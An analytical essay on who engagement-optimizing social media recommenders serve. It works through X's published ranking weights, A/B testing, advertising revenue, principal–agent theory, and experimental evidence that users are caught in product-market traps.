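# Whom Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems Serve: The Principal–Agent Account and the Evolutionary Account

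## How an engagement-optimizing recommender works and who sets its objective

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies did not adopt them widely until the 2010s. Recommender systems now fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and most of them order posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Critics blame this design for a range of harms to users and public life, but they disagree about the cause. Some attribute the harms to the company that sets the software's objective, and others to a selection process that can produce harm without anyone choosing it.

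In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they had subscribed to, and neither had a reshare button. Reshare buttons later let posts spread far beyond their authors' followers. TikTok's "For You" page depends little on whom a user follows and can show posts from strangers. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces this progression and argues that some kind of ranking became a practical necessity along the way. Instagram, for example, reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Engagement-ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which orders posts by time of posting and doesn't predict engagement.

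### One post's way into a feed

X has published enough about its recommender for an outsider to follow a single post through it. Suppose a baker posts a photograph of her bread, and an hour later a user who doesn't follow her opens the app. According to the documentation in X's code release of 15 May (X, 2026), the software first gathers candidate posts. One component keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's record of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, converts each post into a list of the same length, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's, as measured by the dot product. This component retrieves the baker's photograph, perhaps because the user has liked other photographs of bread. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen,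 and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next, a trained model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on the post. X's May documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the photograph, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Platforms use different techniques, but Narayanan finds that nearly all of them base the estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The forecasts are poor for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5 percent on TikTok. But the forecasts are accurate enough in the aggregate to find a post that millions will like, or the few hundred people interested in a niche subject such as sourdough.

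The system then turns the separate probabilities into one number. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

Score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a is one of the possible actions. Actions that X counts as good signs have positive weights; muting, blocking and reporting have negative ones. The software sorts the candidates by score, makes some adjustments and fills the feed from the top.

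In each product, the model learns the probability from users' past behavior, while employees of the platform, the company that runs the service, set the weight by hand. Facebook's formula, introduced in 2018 as "meaningful social interactions", gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5, which lowered the score of any post that users were likely to reshare, although neither the post nor its audience had changed.

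### How a change of weights reverses the order

X has published the weights its recommender gives to different kinds of engagement. In 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, they were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, according to Social Media Today. X published new weights in August 2026, which Social Media Today reported from a reading of the source code by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider. The weight for a reply had fallen to about 5, while the other two were unchanged.

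The example below scores the baker's photograph and a post asking which city has the worst drivers. The probabilities are invented and a little higher than is realistic. The scores are multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

| | Photograph of loaves | Question about drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Probability of a reply | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Probability of a repost | 0.3% | 0.1% |
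| Score with the 2023 weights | 10 + 13.5 + 3 = 26.5 | 2 + 27 + 1 = 30 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 | 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 |

The question about drivers ranks first under the 2023 weights, but the photograph of the loaves does under the 2026 weights. The user's tastes play no part in this reversal. The photograph leads by 10 points on likes and reposts combined, and the question gains one point on it for each unit of reply weight, so the question ranks first only when the reply weight is above 10.

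The example leaves out most of both formulas. X's 2026 weights also include about 20 for copying a post's link, −43 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. Even a one-in-10,000 predicted chance of a report would take 23.4 points off the photograph, more than it earned. Some commentators divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the August code made with AI help, explains that this is a mistake because the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports already received. Rare actions have low predicted probabilities, so they need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score.

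On the same reading, X then multiplies the summed score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user does not follow. That would lower the baker post to 13.5, barely ahead of the drivers post if the user follows the account that posted the latter. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third about 44 percent, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. The formula and these adjustments make up the ranking rule.

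### How a platform chooses between ranking rules

Engineers usually use an A/B test to find out whether a change, such as lowering the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, is an improvement, because they can't show this by argument alone. The platform applies the new weight to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps a control group on the old one, and compares the groups on some measure, such as the share of users who open the app on a given day. Because users were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the new weight.

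Suppose each group has a million members, and 60.3 percent of those with the new rule open the app, compared with 60.0 percent of the control group. The standard error, or the typical size of a gap due to luck, is about 0.07 percentage points. The gap of 0.3 points is more than four times that, so if the platform wants more daily opens, it replaces the old rule with the new one. Platforms have partly automated this cycle of testing and adjusting, which amounts to a form of selection among ranking rules.

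The outcome then depends on what the platform measures and for how long. Narayanan gives two examples from Facebook. Sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a short test and a long one would have supported opposite policies. Most tests are short because a company that constantly changes its product can rarely wait six months for results. In early 2021, Facebook also used surveys of its users to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". The first model suppressed objectionable posts but also reduced how often people opened the app, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

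A/B tests also work only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, and running them longer doesn't remove this limit. If a ranking rule damages an election, the damage affects the control group too, so the comparison may show no difference.

### How engagement becomes advertising revenue

The large social platforms earn most of their money from advertisers. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper that proposes consumer labels for feeds describes two main ways advertisers pay for users' attention. YouTube and TikTok typically charge for each user who sees an advertisement, which suits companies that want people to remember their brand. Facebook and X more often charge when a user does something the advertiser wants, such as clicking a link or buying a product.

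For an advertiser who pays per showing, the arithmetic is short:

revenue per user per day = posts seen × share of posts that are ads × price per ad shown

If a user scrolls past 200 posts a day, and one in ten is an ad that earns half a cent, the platform makes ten cents a day from that user. If a better ranking rule keeps the user scrolling to 220 posts, it makes eleven. Where advertisers pay per action, the expected revenue from each ad shown is the price of the action multiplied by the chance that the user takes it, so a user who often taps and clicks may be worth more than one who only watches. According to the paper, platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they have to sell.

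Platforms know that engagement is only a proxy for revenue. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which led to many misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected viewing time. It now describes its goal as "valued watchtime", which combines predicted viewing time with an estimate of how much the user will value the video. Facebook's 2018 formula included a manually set preference for friends and family, which apparently reduced immediate engagement but which the company hoped would make users more satisfied in the long run.

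### Four parties and what each can see

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in the Google Research paper *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, treat a recommender system as the centre of an ecosystem of users, creators, advertisers and others, each with their own interests. They criticize most recommenders in use for optimizing one user's next recommendation at a time and ignoring the effects on everyone else.

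The platform decides more than any other party. It chooses which actions to predict, how much weight to give each, which metric decides an A/B test and how many advertisements go into the feed. It can also override the ranking. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which staff push a chosen video into feeds until it reaches a set number of views. Narayanan estimates that a person who uses TikTok for an hour a day for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos. The platform has much less information about how that person later feels about the time they spent.

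Users decide what to tap, whom to follow and mute, how long to stay and whether to come back. They see the resulting feed but not the posts that were left out or the scores used to rank posts, and they have no say in setting the weights.

Creators, meaning anyone who posts, paid or unpaid, decide what to make. Boutilier and colleagues stress that a platform can give creators reasons to produce what users would value most but cannot order them to. Creators also have far less information than the platform, since each deals with a small fraction of its users. They do learn how their own posts fared, but the results are erratic. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video has on average 64 times the views of its median video.

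Advertisers decide what to buy and at what price, and they can leave, so a platform has to protect its reputation with them as well as with its users. They also affect the order of unpaid posts. According to the interpretation in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X rearranges posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. Advertisers know the ranking rule no better than users do, and on video services they have trouble telling whether an advertisement worked, because few viewers click on it immediately.

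### What X disclosed in 2026

Outsiders knew little of this in detail until recently. Narayanan wrote in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that Twitter's code release on 31 March 2023 was the first time a major social platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter had to publish the formula's weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code.

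On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to make the company's new recommendation code public within seven days and to issue monthly updates with notes on what had changed, PPC Land reported. X released the code later that month. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, judged the release less transparent than it looked, because earlier versions of the code had contained some of the company's preferences in readable form, whereas a trained model now controlled the selection. X likewise states in its documentation of 15 May that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, and that it leaves the model to infer relevance from users' engagement histories. The company also supplied a small version of the model that anyone can run.

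X published the weights on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a TechCrunch report, describes code that is 10 to 15 times larger than before and includes the parameters for each signal. X also introduced a page where users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can check whether its systems have labeled their accounts or posts. The 2026 formula gives a small weight, 0.004 per predicted second, to the time a user pauses over a post while scrolling. Narayanan had noted that Twitter's 2023 formula seemed to leave this out, and approved because people pause over things they would never choose to endorse.

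Disclosure by other platforms is patchier. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's paper, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides some explanation in its quarterly transparency reports, but platforms do not always tell users when they make major changes to their feeds. Even a complete set of weights would show only what a platform rewards. Experiments are needed to determine how those rewards affect users and creators over time.

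### Two accounts of the harm

The principal–agent account starts from who sets the recommender's objective. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal. On this account, the recommender acts for the platform, which chooses the weights and the measure of success and collects the advertising revenue. Users lose out wherever that objective departs from their welfare, meaning how well off they are by their own considered judgment.

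The evolutionary account explains feeds by which posts, ranking rules and companies last. Posts that hold attention get shown and copied more, ranking rules that raise the measured outcome stay in use, and companies that keep their users' attention earn the money to expand. Over many rounds, this can produce a feed that harms its users, even if no creator, engineer or executive chose the harm.

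## Whom the recommender acts for

The principal–agent account depends on what it means for one party to act for another. In economics, *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) defines an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, decides certain matters for another, the principal, or as the principal's representative. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives a stricter definition, which requires a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions.

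Suppose an executive pays an assistant to pick ten articles for her each morning from the two hundred published overnight. She is the principal and he is the agent. She would like to pay him for choosing well, but she would have to read all two hundred herself to find out whether he had.

Ross's model puts this problem in general form. The agent chooses an act, a. The result, w(a, θ), depends on the act and on chance, written θ. Watching the act would cost the principal too much, so the fee, f, depends only on the result. The agent picks the act that gives him the highest expected utility, and the principal, who foresees this, picks the fee schedule that leaves her best off:

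agent: choose a to maximize E[G(f(w))]

principal: choose f to maximize E[U(w − f(w))]

G is the agent's utility and U is the principal's. The executive has a harder problem than Ross's principal because she can't easily measure even the result, which is how much good the articles did her. If she pays a dollar for every article she opens, the assistant earns most by picking articles with tempting headlines.

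In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguishes two reasons why a principal can't just check the agent's work. With hidden action, she doesn't see what the agent does, so she can't tell whether her assistant read every article or skimmed the first thirty. With hidden information, she sees his choice but doesn't know what he knew when he made it. She can read the ten articles he chose, but only he knows what was in the other 190.

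Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring her (bonding), and the residual loss, which is what she still loses because his decisions differ from the ones that would suit her best. If the executive spends $20 worth of her time each week on spot checks, the assistant spends $5 on a log of what he rejected, and his choices are still worth $15 less to her than the best available, the agency cost is $40 a week.

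### Other meanings of "agent"

The law defines "agent" more narrowly than economics does. *Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) cites the American Law Institute's definition, under which both sides must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The law then treats the agent as a fiduciary, someone in a position of trust. A son who holds his mother's power of attorney may not make himself gifts of her property without authority, even if the document doesn't mention such duties. The standard economic model has no such duties, and its agent works only as hard as the contract makes worthwhile. A platform could therefore be its users' agent in the economic sense but not in the legal one, because users don't have the control over a platform like Facebook that the legal definition requires.

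Computer scientists call a program an agent if it pursues goals with some independence. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a person, a software agent that shops for that person, and a platform that optimizes transaction volume and revenue, each with a different objective. A program's independence doesn't determine whom it serves, because even a fully autonomous program might work for either the shopper or the shop.

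Economists also assign the labels in different ways. In *Engagement Maximization* (2022), the platform is the principal and the user is the agent, because the platform designs the flow of information and the user decides when to stop looking. Arrow likewise makes a public utility the principal and its customer the agent, since only the customer knows how much she wants the service. In these models, the labels indicate who sets the terms and who responds. They don't specify whose interests the arrangement is supposed to serve, which is the question about recommenders.

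### Platform and software, user and platform

The principal–agent account describes two relationships. The platform uses software to rank posts, and the user leaves the choice of posts to the platform. Only in the second do both parties have interests of their own.

Jensen and Meckling expect agents to depart from their principals' interests because both sides try to maximize their own utility, but a ranking formula has no utility to maximize. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which is about personal AI assistants, asks whether principal–agent theory can apply to an agent without intentions. It treats the assistant as a function from inputs to outputs and checks whether the outputs vary with something they shouldn't. An assistant fails the check if, on average, it recommends more expensive products to people it has inferred to be rich, although they never asked it to consider their wealth. This is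 a sensible way to find a loss without guessing at motives. But the gap it finds between what the principal wanted and what the software did can come from a bad instruction or a training error as easily as from someone pursuing their own interest.

YouTube's click-based ranking led to misleading thumbnails, a problem the company could discover only by monitoring the software. But the software wasn't favoring itself at YouTube's expense.

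People inside the company can act against its interests. Jensen and Meckling find agency costs at every level of an organization, because managers depend on subordinates whom they can't fully control. An engineer whose promotion depends on raising daily opens might push through a ranking rule that raises them this quarter and drives users away next year. The conflict there is between employee and employer, and the recommender is the employee's tool. The software itself, then, can "act for the platform" only in the sense of being its instrument. The conflict of interest that matters for users is between them and the company.

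### One agent with several principals

People other than users also care how a platform ranks posts. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study cases in which one agent's action affects several principals who want different things. They call the agency delegated when the principals voluntarily give the agent the right to decide, as manufacturers do when they sell through a shared broker. They call it intrinsic when the agent already has that right and others try to influence how he uses it, as state and federal governments do when they both tax the same firm.

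A platform already holds the right to rank posts on its own service, so it looks more like a case of intrinsic common agency. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal offers the agent a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent responds to the sum of the offers. Advertisers fit this model well because they pay when their ads are shown or clicked. Shareholders fit too, and Bernheim and Whinston treat them as a single principal even when they disagree, because company procedures produce one collective decision about managers' pay.

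Users fit the role of principal badly. Suppose a platform can show a user either a lively feed, for which advertisers will pay 12 cents a day, or a calm one, for which they will pay 10. On reflection, the user values the calm feed at 5 cents a day more than the lively one. If she could offer the platform 3 cents a day in return for the calm feed, it would earn 13 cents and choose that feed, and both would gain. But a free service usually gives her no way to make that offer. She can leave, which would cost the platform 12 cents a day, but she would also lose everything she likes about the service. So she stays, and the platform shows her the lively feed.

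That same year, Bernheim and Whinston analyzed a related situation in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, where each bidder names a price for every action the auctioneer might take. With complete information and a plausible restriction on how bidders behave, the auctioneer takes an efficient action. But the action is efficient only for the auctioneer and the bidders as a group, and users place no bids.

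Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022) point out in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* that a system that has to satisfy listeners and podcasters, or users and advertisers, can't align fully with any one group. Each group has some hold on the platform, so the platform can't simply ignore any of them. But the platform decides how to trade off their interests, and it has reason to give each group weight according to how much it would lose if that group left.

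### The argument, premise by premise

The principal–agent account then comes to this:

1. The objective shapes what the recommender shows.
2. The platform chooses the objective.
3. The platform gains when the recommender meets the objective.
4. Users rely on the recommender's choices, which they can neither inspect nor control.
5. So the recommender acts for the platform, and users bear the cost wherever the objective departs from their welfare.

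There is good evidence that the objective shapes the feed. Changing one weight in X's formula reversed the order of the baker's loaves and the question about drivers. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) likewise finds, in a model of repeated recommendations, that the policy that maximizes engagement differs from the one that maximizes the user's utility. The feed also depends on creators and users, because a recommender can only rank what creators post and learns its estimates from what users did before. A user who clicks only on bread will see a lot of bread under almost any weights. For the argument to hold, a different objective only has to produce a noticeably different feed from the same posts and users.

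The platform chooses the objective in the sense that its employees set the weights and pick the measures of success. Jensen and Meckling would object to this wording. They regard a firm as a legal fiction that behaves like a market, balancing many people's conflicting aims, and they think it a mistake to credit organizations with motives. The warning is fair, but people still make the choice. Employees at Facebook decided how much a reshare should count and later reduced its weight.

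Competition is a more serious difficulty. If any platform that gave up engagement soon lost its users and advertisers to a rival, platforms would have no real choice, and selection among companies would explain more than anyone's decision would. Facebook and X have each made a large cut to a weight that rewarded engagement, and both are still in business, so platforms have some room to choose. Neither change shows how much revenue a platform could afford to give up for its users' sake.

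Most of the evidence that platforms gain when the objective is met comes from advertising. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who resist a recommender by agreeing to give high ratings to items they would otherwise have rated at zero. If the platform's payoff is total engagement, which it can sell to advertisers, even this protest makes the platform better off. In practice, the link between objective and profit is looser. For example, a Facebook team that hit a short-term target by sending extra notifications would have hurt the company. Platforms generally gain from meeting their objective, and they revise it when they notice that they aren't gaining.

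The premise about users is overstated, because they can inspect and control a small part of what they rely on. They can follow and mute accounts and mark posts as uninteresting, and anyone can now read X's weights. But Smith and colleagues describe how little most people gain from this. Users make up theories about what "the algorithm" rewards, act on them, and are annoyed when nothing happens. Some TikTok users are careful about which videos they finish, in case the wrong one distorts their feed. When Twitter moved away from its chronological feed in 2016 and Instagram followed, users had no say in the decision, so they protested through the hashtags #RIPTwitter and #RIPInstagram. Even a user who knows every weight doesn't see the posts that the ranking left out.

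The two halves of the conclusion need different support. The recommender acts for the platform because the platform sets its objective and profits from it, whether or not users rely on the recommender. A vending machine acts for its owner in the same sense.

Users are worse off only if the recommender's choices actually depart from their welfare, and the four premises don't include that claim. An agency relationship alone doesn't guarantee such a departure. Ross found that for some pairs of preferences, and for a broad class of payoffs, the need to motivate the agent causes no loss of efficiency. Formal models and measurement are needed to determine whether engagement and welfare diverge, and how far.

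The harm must also stay with users rather than reach the platform. If a user is worse off and leaves, the platform loses the advertising revenue she brought in, so it has a reason to care about the harm. Reliance matters here because a user who can't compare her feed with the one she might have had will find it hard to tell that she has a reason to leave.

### Did users delegate anything?

One could accept all of this and still deny that users are principals, on the grounds that they are customers, or perhaps just an audience, and never appointed the platform to act for them. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica et al., 2026) takes this view of older search and recommendation systems. On its account, no part of such a system has to act on the user's behalf. Users advocate for themselves, and pleasing them is a constraint on the companies rather than a goal. The paper contrasts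 these systems with AI agents that interpret a person's wishes and book a hotel for her. Those agents do have to represent the user, because she may never see the alternatives.

If this is right, economists already have names for the harm, and calling it an "agency cost" would add only a suggestion of betrayal. Users who can't judge a feed's quality before spending years on it suffer an ordinary market failure, like someone who buys a car with a hidden fault. Damage to people outside the transaction, such as citizens who never open the app but live with the election result, is an externality.

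Arrow's definition makes platforms their users' agents, but only because it is so broad. It requires only that one person's action affect both that person and another. On this definition a careless driver is the agent of whoever he hits, and a polluter is the agent of society, a usage Arrow admits may seem odd. Platforms would be their users' agents only in the sense that a factory is the agent of its neighbors, which is compatible with the externality view.

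A better reply starts from the user's reliance on the platform and keeps to Jensen and Meckling's stricter definition. A user who opens a ranked feed lets the platform choose among more posts than she could read. Choosing posts is the service, and it involves authority to decide. Arrow's example of a physician and a patient has the same structure. The patient relies on the physician because he knows more, which is also why she can't check whether he was as diligent as he could have been. Rothschild and colleagues argue that users of older systems stay close enough to the underlying information to correct mistakes. That is plausible for search results, where the user can open several links and compare them, but much less plausible for a feed that shows one video at a time.

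Platforms also describe the service as something they do for the user, with phrases such as "For You", "meaningful social interactions" and "valued watchtime". These phrases affect what users can reasonably expect, even though they aren't contracts and nobody treats every slogan as a promise. If a feed were labeled "sorted to maximize our advertising revenue" and people then trusted it less, they must have been relying on a different understanding of it.

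The protests of 2016 and 2017 complicate the reply. Many Twitter and Instagram users had signed up for a chronological feed and were angry when the companies began choosing for them, so it is hard to say that they delegated the choice. Those who stayed came to depend on the companies' choices anyway. It is easier to say that people who joined TikTok for its recommendations delegated the choice.

On balance the reply works, but only for a limited range of cases. Users entrust the platform with selecting posts, so when it knowingly or carelessly selects posts that they would judge worse on reflection, "agency cost" fairly describes what they lose. The election remains an externality. Lost sleep falls in between, because it results from the platform's selection, but few users asked the platform to decide when they should stop. The label matters in practice because a legal duty of loyalty makes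 sense only if there is a relationship that calls for loyalty.

### Hard cases

Most of the premises also hold for a supermarket shelf. The supermarket decides what goes at eye level, the placement affects what people buy, and the supermarket profits. Shoppers can still see the whole shelf and reach the bottom row, and few mistake the arrangement for advice. The shelf acts for the supermarket, and the shopper is a customer. She would have a stronger case for being more than a customer if the supermarket hid all but ten products, chose a different ten for each shopper and labeled them "For You".

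Those who deny that users are principals can best compare the recommender to an estate agent whose commission comes from the seller. The buyer gets free help and relies on some of it, but a sensible buyer knows that the agent works for the seller. Likewise, people who know that advertisers pay for their feed should expect it to serve advertisers. The analogy's weakness is that a buyer can inspect the house before paying for it.

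A financial adviser who lives on commission is again paid by the other side, yet his client has plainly delegated something to him, because she asked what to buy and he agreed to advise her. So knowing who pays isn't enough to identify the principal. *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985) describes a purer case, in which rival firms hand their marketing to one shared agent and pay it by commission. The model has an equilibrium in which all the firms charge the collusive price. The agent serves all of its principals well, and the customers, who aren't among them, pay higher prices. The adviser's client has a complaint that those customers lack, because he presented himself as working for her. The more a feed's owner presents it as a selection made for the user, the closer the feed is to the adviser's case.

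Suppose a public broadcaster has no advertisers or shareholders and is required by law to serve the public. It still sets its recommender's objective, and its viewers still can't see what the recommender passed over. If its managers defend their budget with viewing figures, they have a reason to maximize viewing time, much as a commercial platform does. If they take their educational mission very seriously, they may fill the screen with documentaries that viewers don't want, even on reflection. In both cases the recommender acts for the broadcaster and may fail the viewer, so the account doesn't depend on advertising or greed.

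A subscription service has a different incentive from an advertising-funded platform, but the company still controls the recommender. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in $10 whether she watches for two hours or sixty, as long as she renews. The company therefore gains less from each extra hour than an advertising-funded platform would, and has more reason to care whether she thinks the service is worth the money. But it may still use viewing time to predict who will renew, and so end up ranking films to increase viewing time. Its interests can also conflict with hers in other ways. If some films cost the company less per viewing than others, it has a reason to recommend the cheaper ones, and she would have trouble noticing.

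## Why a platform's objective departs from its users' welfare

A company that controls a recommender and profits from it may serve its users well, just as a bakery can profit from good bread. Users lose out only if the company can earn more by giving them something worse, which depends largely on how many of them would leave.

A platform's revenue is the number of users who stay multiplied by what it earns from each:

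revenue = users who stay × revenue per user

The platform can raise revenue per user by creating value. If it gets better at finding sourdough videos that a home baker is glad to have watched, she watches more of them and both sides gain. It can also extract value by replacing one of those videos with something she will watch for longer and wish she hadn't. Extraction makes the service worth less to users like her, so some will leave. It still raises total revenue when the percentage gain in revenue per user outweighs the percentage loss of users. A change that raises revenue per user by 10 percent and drives away 4 percent of users raises total revenue by 5.6 percent (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If it drives away 12 percent, total revenue falls by about 3 percent. Creation and extraction can both lengthen viewing time, so an A/B test that compares only viewing time doesn't show which one occurred.

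### A feed with two kinds of item

Suppose a feed contains two kinds of item (the numbers are invented). Item A holds a user for 3 minutes and is worth +2 to her by her own considered judgment. Item B holds her for 8 minutes and is worth −1. The platform earns money by the minute and chooses b, the share of the feed's slots that go to B. On average, each slot then gives:

minutes = 3(1 − b) + 8b = 3 + 5b

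value to the user = 2(1 − b) − b = 2 − 3b

The user stays only while the average value is at least k, the value to her of her best alternative, or outside option. Economists call this the participation constraint. Here, 2 − 3b ≥ k, so b can't exceed (2 − k)/3. Minutes rise with b, so the platform sets b at that limit.

| User's situation | Outside option per slot | Share of B | Minutes per slot | Minutes in a 12-slot session | Value of the session to her |
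|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of A only, for comparison | – | 0 | 3 | 36 | +24 |
| A rival worth 1, free to leave | 1 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 56 | +12 |
| No rival, free to leave | 0 | 2/3 | 6.33 | 76 | 0 |
| A rival worth 1, leaving costs 1.5 | −0.5 | 5/6 | 7.17 | 86 | −6 |

B produces a net loss for the platform and the user combined. If a minute of attention earns the platform 0.1 in the same units, A yields a total of 2.3 and B yields −0.2. The platform still prefers B because the user has no way to pay it for A, as with the lively and calm feeds.

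In every row but the first, the user ends up with exactly the value of her outside option, and better content doesn't help her. If her outside option is 0 and creators improve A until it is worth +3, the platform can raise the share of B from two-thirds to three-quarters, which still leaves her with 0.

The platform favors items that gain the most minutes per unit of value taken from users, not harmful items as such. Suppose a third item, C, holds the user for 6 minutes and is worth +1. Replacing A with C gains 3 minutes and loses 1 unit of value, whereas replacing A with B gains 5 minutes and loses 3 units. If a rival platform is worth 1 to users, the platform would fill the whole feed with C. Much of what people dislike about their feeds may be mediocre items like C rather than awful ones.

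### What competition and lock-in do

The threat of leaving for a rival worth 1 halves the share of B, even if the user never switches. Lock-in weakens that threat. If switching means losing friends and old posts worth 1.5 to her, the rival is worth only −0.5, and the platform can make the average item harmful without losing her. She isn't making a mistake by staying, since leaving would be no better.

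Competition can help users much more if switching is free and they can judge feeds accurately. A platform that shows one-third B offers users an average value of 1. A competitor that cuts B's share to 30 percent offers 1.1 and attracts all the users. The first platform then has to cut B further, and this continues until both show only A, because each platform would rather get 3 minutes per slot from half the users than have no users.

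The feed a user gets can also depend on other users' alternatives. Suppose half of users have an outside option of 1 and half have 0, and the platform has to show everyone the same mix. With one-third B, it keeps everyone and averages 4.67 minutes per slot. With two-thirds B, it loses the half with the better option, and the average over all the original users is 3.17. It therefore chooses one-third B, which benefits the users whose outside option is 0. They lose this benefit if fewer than about a quarter of users have the better option, because the platform then gets more total minutes by letting that group leave. They also lose it if the platform can set a different mix for each user, as a personalized recommender allows, because it then shows them two-thirds B.

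Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that real competition in social media is weak. Large platforms have more data, more of any user's friends are already on them, and their rivals also depend on advertising. TikTok did grow very fast against established companies, but Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok, and the rivals that copied it, mainly found better ways to predict engagement.

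TikTok's growth shows that lock-in has limits, but it doesn't show that users gained. Many people have several of these apps and don't have to leave one to try another. The companies then compete for a user's next ten minutes rather than for her membership, and a feed that is worse for her may win.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

The value of leaving a platform also depends on what other people do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with US college students. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers asked students whether they would give up their accounts for four weeks in return for various sums, and narrowed the sums to find, to within $20, the least each student would accept.

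To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would draw an offer at random. A student selected for the study would get the computer's offer if it was above the lowest price she had accepted, and would otherwise keep her account. Asking for more than she needed therefore couldn't raise her payment, but it could make her miss a deal she would have liked.

The researchers set the price in three situations. In the first, the student left alone. In the second, the researchers had also asked the other participating students at her university to leave in exchange for money. In the third, she decided whether all the participating students, including her, would leave together, and she could give up money to make that happen.

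| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving after the others have been asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A user is in the trap if she prefers using the product to being left out, but would be better off if nobody used it. Their definitions also let us estimate the loss from being left out. The $55 is the difference between using TikTok and not using it while others do. If using TikTok leaves the average user $24 worse off than she would be in a world without it, then being left out leaves her $79 worse off, since −24 − (−79) = 55. The corresponding loss for Instagram is $53. In terms of the two-item example, the outside option is far below zero, so users stay.

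Users vary widely around these averages. By this measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would be better off without the platform, and the median Instagram user would need to be paid $10 to accept everyone leaving. When users were asked directly, the ranking reversed, with only 33 percent of TikTok users saying they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users for Instagram. The evidence that many students are in a trap is therefore stronger than the evidence of how large the trap is on either platform.

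There are other reasons for caution. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users the researchers approached were willing to take part. Those who refused to join the Instagram study seemed to like the app more, though 39 percent of them also said they would prefer a world without it. No mass departure took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of one at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

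The researchers also ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or were confused by the questions. Users valued the map apps' existence highly.

An agreement to quit TikTok might not hold, because the average user still wanted $39 to leave when the researchers had asked everyone else to leave. Many students would therefore have liked to stay while most others left. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person is better off using the app whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when they all use it.

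The experiment measured the value of whole apps without isolating the recommender, and a chronological Instagram might trap people too. But the result undermines the usual argument that people must benefit from a service because they keep choosing it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. In their examples, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. In the two-item example, lowering the outside option from 0 to −0.5 gains the platform 0.83 minutes per slot without improving any item.

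For the same reason, they doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would necessarily free users from the trap. A student benefits from a rival platform only if her friends use it too.

### Measured minutes and unmeasured value

The two-item example assumes that the platform knows what each item is worth to the user. In practice, it records minutes and clicks precisely but has only rough evidence, such as surveys, of how people later judge the time they spent. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

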